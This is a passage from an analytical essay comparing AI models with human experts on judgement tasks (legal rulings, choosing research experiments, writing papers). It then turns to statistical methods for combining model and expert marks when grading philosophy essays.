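Each version had only seven or eight judges on average, so each figure is rough. But the judges departed from the law most often when following it would have cost the injured passenger $500,000 and its wording gave them some discretion. Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges found the cap unjust. The passenger's injuries were severe, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

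Some of these departures may not have been errors. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the state where both people lived, because the legal materials in the case allow a court to weigh other connections. One judge reasonably chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Under Wyoming's rule, which leaves much less room for argument, the judges followed the law in 77 per cent of cases if all four versions count equally. That makes the gap between them and GPT-5 about half as large as it first appears. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, and some probably made mistakes, such as getting the passenger's home state wrong.

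In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court ruled the cap unconstitutional. The ruling shows that courts can come to reject a rule that a perfectly obedient judge would have applied. That doesn't mean the judges in the experiment were correct, because they had no authority to strike down the cap and the court's reason was the right to a jury trial. Still, law develops partly through judges who notice that a rule gives a bad result. Posner and Saran say their experiment can't answer whether AI judges should follow the law as written or as judges apply it.

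Strictness also has advantages, since people can predict what a strict judge will do and trust that others in the same position will be treated the same way. But the law students' results suggest that strictness isn't a sign of expertise. GPT-5's 200 runs are also more like one judge deciding 200 times than like 200 judges. A court staffed by copies of GPT-5 would produce no dissents, which lawyers often find useful when they ask a later court to change the law.

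The weaker models' results show that similar scores can have different causes. GPT-4.1 followed the law half the time, almost exactly as often as the judges, but it always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule. It seems to have applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's instructions were. From the scores alone, GPT-4.1 might have seemed the model most like the judges.

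### Designing experiments

AI research allows a direct comparison of models and experts on a task with measurable results. Jaffe and Sherburn's main test measures what they call experimental taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model being tested writes no code. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back. Everyone uses the same agent, so a model can't do well merely because it programs well.

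Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, has a numerical score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same coding agent as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, over at most five days.

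Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

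The models weren't better at everything. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied by luck, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model examine 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most adjusted or combined known methods. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions, which may mean that a few days isn't long enough to invent something, or that the tasks didn't require it.

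### Papers marked by the original researchers

A researcher also has to decide what would count as an answer to a question, and when an idea has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, computing power, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers behind the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

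They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also presented weak negative results as real findings, and neither agent used half of its budget.

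The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the researchers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the design. So the models could find at least some of the faults in their papers and still fail to fix them. These are separate skills, so a good score for criticising arguments would not have predicted the result.

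Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that blind reviewing has worse problems. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the other would reject half of those it accepts. A developer could also submit many AI papers and announce only the acceptances. Disagreement on that scale mostly affects borderline papers, though, and the two AI papers were not borderline. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

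The result fits with what METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. The same agents did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement. In a heading of its full report, quoted by Cooper and colleagues, METR says more bluntly that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts".

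### Why the results differ

TasteVal included newer models, which explains part of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a finding from February was out of date by October. But they also tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the researchers rejected, and it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts. The same model was therefore nearly as good as leading researchers at improving a known score, but far below them at writing a paper.

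Studies also differ in whether they score a research judgement by how it turned out or by whether experts agree with it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses expert agreement. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, about as often as by chance. Anthropic then had them discuss their scores and kept the pairs on which they were confident. It estimates that researchers agree with the resulting labels 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time. Nobody can tell whether the other 40 per cent of its choices were mistakes without carrying out the projects.

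| Task | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a known score | Claude Opus 5.5 | Measured result | 2.30 times the best experts' efficiency |
| Improve a known score | Claude Opus 4.8 | Measured result | 0.84 times |
| Improve a hidden score | Claude Opus 5.0 | Measured result | 0.54 times |
| Choose between proposals | Claude Fable 5 | Researchers' preferences | 60% agreement, compared with 77% for researchers |
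| Write a publishable paper | Claude Opus 4.8 | Original researchers' marks | 2/6 and 1/6 |

The third row comes closest to isolating the effect of checking. Jaffe and Sherburn took four of their tasks and stopped telling the models how they would score the work, so the models had to invent their own measures of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best experts' to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts also never had to work without the score, so this isn't a fair comparison between models and people. But the fall suggests that a good part of a model's advantage depends on seeing whether an attempt has worked.

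Hidden scores don't explain everything, because somebody had still set the goal in those tasks, whereas the agents writing papers had to decide for themselves what would settle the question. The agents also had six days to match work that had taken the researchers months. A researcher starting from nothing with six days might not have produced a publishable paper either, so a shadow evaluation that included such a researcher would be a better test. However, the agents stopped early with money left, so more time alone might not have helped them.

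### What carries over to philosophy

Philosophy has no score to improve, so the worry is that models have got better at everything except what philosophers need. The argument against this is that the skills overlap. A model that learns from mathematics to spot an invalid step can also spot one in an argument about free will, and whether an objection addresses what the author said is close to a factual question. Shulman's proposal to carry over ways of reasoning that work on checkable questions depends on this kind of overlap.

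There is some evidence that language models' judgement is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' skill at choosing experiments may have improved as their general ability grew, without developers training for it directly. The best scores on Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, which mostly measures how well models rate arguments, also keep rising. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect that, if the trend continues, models will get close to the highest possible score for rating arguments around August 2027.

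The rise doesn't show what caused the improvement. Developers may have trained their models on better philosophical writing, or paid philosophers to grade the models' answers. A developer could find out by training a model further on only mathematics and code, then checking whether it rates arguments better than before.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue the opposite in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One reason to expect this gap is that developers can reward models automatically for maths and code, but not for a promising research direction or a deep objection. METR's latest results fit this view. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added more open-ended tasks.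 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

That is good evidence of a gap, including in philosophy. It is harder to show that the gap is growing, because the answer depends on whether one measures it in absolute or proportional terms. On the four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn ran both ways, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an efficiency of 0.14 with the score visible and 0.057 with it hidden, while Claude Opus 5.0 had 1.12 and 0.54. The absolute gap grew from about 0.08 to 0.58. But hiding the score reduced efficiency by 60 per cent for the older model and 51 per cent for the newer one, so the proportional gap stayed about the same. If that pattern held for philosophy, models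 would go on improving there too, from a lower starting point.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their known views in this debate could influence how they do the research, and that they want people who disagree with them on the team. They also plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models. Their argument doesn't depend on the gap growing. If half of a job is easy to check and a model does that half a hundred times faster, the whole job still takes just over half the original time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100).

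Training models directly on open-ended tasks may not close the gap quickly either. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators doubts that getting better at one hard-to-verify test carries over to others, because models would already be much stronger if it did. If that doubt is right, a model that learned to rate critiques as Cooper does might be no better at judging which philosophical project is worth starting.

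The results from other fields support some uses in philosophy more than others. Predicting the results of a new survey of philosophers is forecasting, and a tester can score it like any other forecast. Finding a gap in an argument resembles the reviewing that the AI reviewers did fairly well on the agents' papers. The agents failed at deciding what to do about such gaps. A philosopher whose argument has met a serious objection has to choose whether to patch it, rebuild it or give it up, and adding a caveat is often worse than any of these.

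The legal experiments suggest another risk, that a model may accept whatever a stated principle implies, as GPT-5 did with Wyoming's rule. A philosopher who finds that a principle gives a terrible result in some case may reject the principle, much as some of the judges seem to have avoided the cap. Accepting the result is sometimes right, because intuitions about cases can be mistaken. A tester could look for this habit by giving a model a series of principles, each with a well-known counterexample, and recording whether it gives up the principle or the intuition. Philosophers disagree about many of these cases and rarely make the same choice every time, so a model that always kept the principle would differ from most of them.

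## Combining model answers with a small number of expert judgements

Someone with 10,000 philosophy essays to mark and a few days of experts' time can use both experts and models. Several models could mark every essay, the experts' marks on a sample could be used to correct a model's marks, or the experts could mark only the essays that are difficult for models. How well each option works depends largely on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

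### How much is a panel of models worth?

Averaging several judges' marks helps because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The error in their average then has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* times a single judge's. With *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times a single judge's, so the panel is worth

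*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here. Nor does averaging remove a bias that all the judges share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the answer given by most of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more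 sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped very little.

Using models from different developers might make their errors less correlated, but the evidence is mixed. In Kohli's main test, errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to judge product labels, reports a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations beat the panel's best member, but was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

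*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 33 per cent, though some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two points more often. More accurate models made more similar errors, a trend also reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If that trend has continued, current models share more of their errors than these older ones did.

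The correlation between models' errors is easy to overestimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three models' forecasting errors correlated at 0.77 across 568 questions, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the paper defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads have made no mistake, but their errors are perfectly correlated by this definition.

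Using one expert's marks as the standard for essays creates a similar problem, because whenever that expert marks carelessly, every model appears to make the same error. The tester should therefore average several experts' marks for each essay before estimating *r*. Correlating the models' marks instead of their errors does not solve the problem, because good judges' marks agree when they are right. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between models' scores, but these correlations probably overstate how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

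A human expert may add more to a panel than another model does. Suppose three equally accurate models have errors that correlate at 0.6, which makes them worth 1.36 independent judges. A fourth such model raises this to 1.43. Adding an equally accurate expert instead, whose errors correlate with the models' at only 0.2, raises it to 1.82.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same diagnosis than a model and a physician were. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, a physician included it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. Adding one physician's answers to a model's improved the results for all five models, even though four of them outperformed the average physician. Philosophers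 who studied the same texts that models learned from might add less, and a tester would have to measure how much they add.

### Correcting a model's marks with experts' marks

Adding models won't correct a panel that is too generous, but a few expert marks can. In *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, a model rates every item and experts rate a small random sample. The estimate of the average mark that the experts would have given is

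model's mean over all items + mean of (expert's mark − model's mark) over the items the experts rated

Suppose the model's average mark is 0.62, and on the sample the experts also marked, its marks average 0.15 higher than theirs. The estimate is then 0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47. This estimate is right on average, however biased the model is, because the second term subtracts the model's bias.

The model's quality determines how precise the estimate is. Suppose the experts rate 100 essays and the model rates those and 10,000 others. Both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 0.25, and they correlate at 0.8. The variance of the gap between an expert's mark and the model's is

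0.25² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.025

If we average the model's marks over the 10,000 other essays, the variance of the estimate is 0.025 ÷ 100 + 0.0625 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.000256. The average of *k* expert marks alone has a variance of 0.0625 ÷ *k*, so the same precision without the model would take about 244 expert marks instead of 100.

The gain shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At 0.5 the gap varies as much as the experts' marks do, so the tester gains nothing, and below that the method does harm. At 0.3, the 100 expert marks are worth only 71, and the tester would do better to ignore the model. (The break-even point is lower if the model's marks vary less than the experts'.)

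Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the model's marks a weight, λ:

experts' mean + λ × (model's mean over all items − model's mean over the experts' items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 removes the model's influence. The best λ is the covariance between the expert marks and the model's marks, divided by (1 + *n*/*N*) times the variance of the model's marks. Here *n* is the number of expert marks and *N* is the number of other items that the model marked. When the two sets of marks have equal standard deviations and *N* is much larger than *n*, the best λ is close to their correlation.

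| Correlation between model and expert | Worth of 100 expert marks, basic method | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 244 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the tester knows the best weight, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from the same few expert marks. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted method can therefore do slightly worse than the experts' marks alone. For normally distributed marks and a very large number of model ratings, it helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.10 with 100 expert marks and 0.24 with 20. Using the same marks to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make the margin too narrow. The tester can avoid this by splitting the expert marks in half, calculating a weight from each half and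 applying it to the other.

The correlation between model and human judgements may well be low. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two answers was better 68 per cent of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons, the correlation is only 0.37. Adding 10,000 further model judgements to 100 human ones would then give the same precision as 78 human judgements alone with the basic method, or 115 with the best weight.

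The experts must mark a random sample of the essays, because the method assumes that the model's average bias is the same on the essays they didn't mark. Suppose the model marks dull essays 0.3 too high and all others 0.1 too high. If the experts mark only the dull ones, the correction will lower the average mark across all the essays by 0.3.

The tester may sample some kinds of essay more heavily, provided each essay's chance of selection is known. A selected essay that had a one in two chance then counts twice, and one that had a one in 20 chance counts 20 times. Newer methods, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reviews and extends, let earlier results influence which items the experts see next, but the calculation must account for how each item was chosen.

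Jane Paik Kim (2026) calculates how many expert marks such a study needs in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. To match the precision of *n*\* expert marks alone, a tester needs at least *n*\* × (1 − *ρ*²) expert marks, however many essays the model marks, where *ρ* is the correlation between model and expert marks. For example, if *ρ*² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 expert marks takes at least 60 expert marks, or 65 with 2,000 model marks.

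Kim also suggests collecting more expert marks where the model predicts them badly. This can matter because agreement between experts and models can vary widely. In a study of empathic communication that she cites, kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. But in her examples, varying the sampling rate reduced the number of expert marks needed by at most 13 per cent. For essays, estimating the correlation separately for each quality would probably be more useful.

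Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the model to be as good as an expert, as a replacement test does. It suits questions about averages, such as whether one model writes better critiques than another on average. But it doesn't correct individual marks, so a worthless critique that the model marks 0.9 keeps that mark even when the estimated average is exactly right. As with replacement tests, one-boxers and two-boxers on Newcomb's problem may need separate estimates.

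### Referring difficult cases to experts

A student cares about her own mark, not the average. To make individual marks more accurate, the tester can send experts the cases where the model's mark is most likely to be wrong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simple rule of this kind. A person and a machine decide independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the machine is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

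0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

It needs an average of 1.38 people per case. A majority vote of three people, where the third votes only if the first two disagree, needs an average of 2.42 people and is right 78.4 per cent of the time.

Berger and colleagues also tried the rule on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, fake videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. The machine alone was even more accurate on all six, so there was no reason to involve people if only accuracy mattered. On a contested question, though, nobody could show that the machine was better.

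It would be cheaper to let several models mark everything and consult experts only when the models disagree. Kohli's results suggest how well this might work. The nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and their majority was wrong on about 251 of those. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02 per cent of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

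Referring every disagreement to experts would therefore have caught 90 per cent of the errors, but the experts would have had to judge two-thirds of the items. The remaining 29 errors would have been missed because every model on the panel approved them. Referring only the items on which a single model is uncertain has the same weakness, since a model can be confident and wrong. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9, and if other models scored it as highly, no expert would see it.

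The remedy is to send the experts all the cases on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. Suppose the models disagree about 600 of the 10,000 essays. The experts mark all 600, plus 200 chosen at random from the other 9,400. Each of the 200 represents 47 essays, so if the experts find serious errors in six of them, about 280 of the 9,400 probably contain serious errors. The tester can't identify most of those essays from the sample, but does learn that the models' agreement isn't reliable enough.

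*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes measuring how often a hospital clinician and a model are wrong on the same case before anyone relies on the model. In its invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, so the model is a worse safety check than its accuracy suggests. Researchers could do the same for philosophy essays, but only for faults that can be verified, such as an objection to a claim that the criticised author never made.

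Experts can check a model only if they judge independently of it. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite their 20 hours of training in using AI. Models also adopt experts' answers. In 58 cases from another trial, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, and 3 per cent when it answered first.

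Seeing the model's answer can still be useful. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses after getting AI advice. They also abandoned some correct ones, but every specialist benefited overall. The expert should therefore mark first, then look at the model's mark and reasons, and keep both marks, as when experts discuss their marks with one another.

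In philosophy, referring a case to an expert may not settle it, because experts may also disagree about the essays on which models disagree. If the question is whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on which expert the tester asks. It would be better to ask several and report how their answers split.

### Responsibility and the next generation of experts

These calculations include errors and hours of expert time, but not who is responsible for a verdict. Berger and colleagues point out that under their rule at least one person always approves the final decision. This is an advantage because that person has already reached the same decision independently, so they should be able to explain it. If experts see only the cases on which models disagree, no person has judged the rest. A hospital ethics committee that worked this way could, in most cases, give a family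 only the models' reasons.

A signature doesn't solve the problem if the person signing has no time to read the case. Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the authority to pause a clinical model and the duty to order a new audit after any major update. A university could similarly name someone who can withdraw a model from marking, and give every student the right to have a philosopher read her essay. Both take expert time, as does collecting a new sample of expert marks whenever the model changes.

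Referral could also reduce the supply of experts. People learn to mark essays partly by marking ordinary ones, which a model would take over. If a junior philosopher needs to mark 1,000 essays to become good at it and marks 500 a year, having a model take over nine-tenths of the marking would lengthen the training from two years to 20. The remaining essays will also be unusually hard, and a beginner learns little from hard cases without having seen many easy ones. None of the studies above followed trainees, so the size of this effect is unknown, and practising with a good model might offset some of it.

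The random sample could help train new experts, because it contains easy and hard essays in their usual proportions. Trainees could mark it alongside the experts, without seeing the model's marks, and then discuss the differences. Their marks shouldn't count towards the correction until they agree with the experts' about as well as the experts agree with one another. The training makes the sample more expensive, but without it there may eventually be nobody qualified to provide the expert marks.

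Models may also need new human work. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeatedly trained very small models on text the models had written. A single model got worse over ten rounds. Dividing the data among four models gave better results over the ten rounds overall, and mixing in some of the original human text also helped. These results may not apply to current models, which are much larger, but they are a reason not to assume that models could keep learning philosophy if philosophers stopped writing it.
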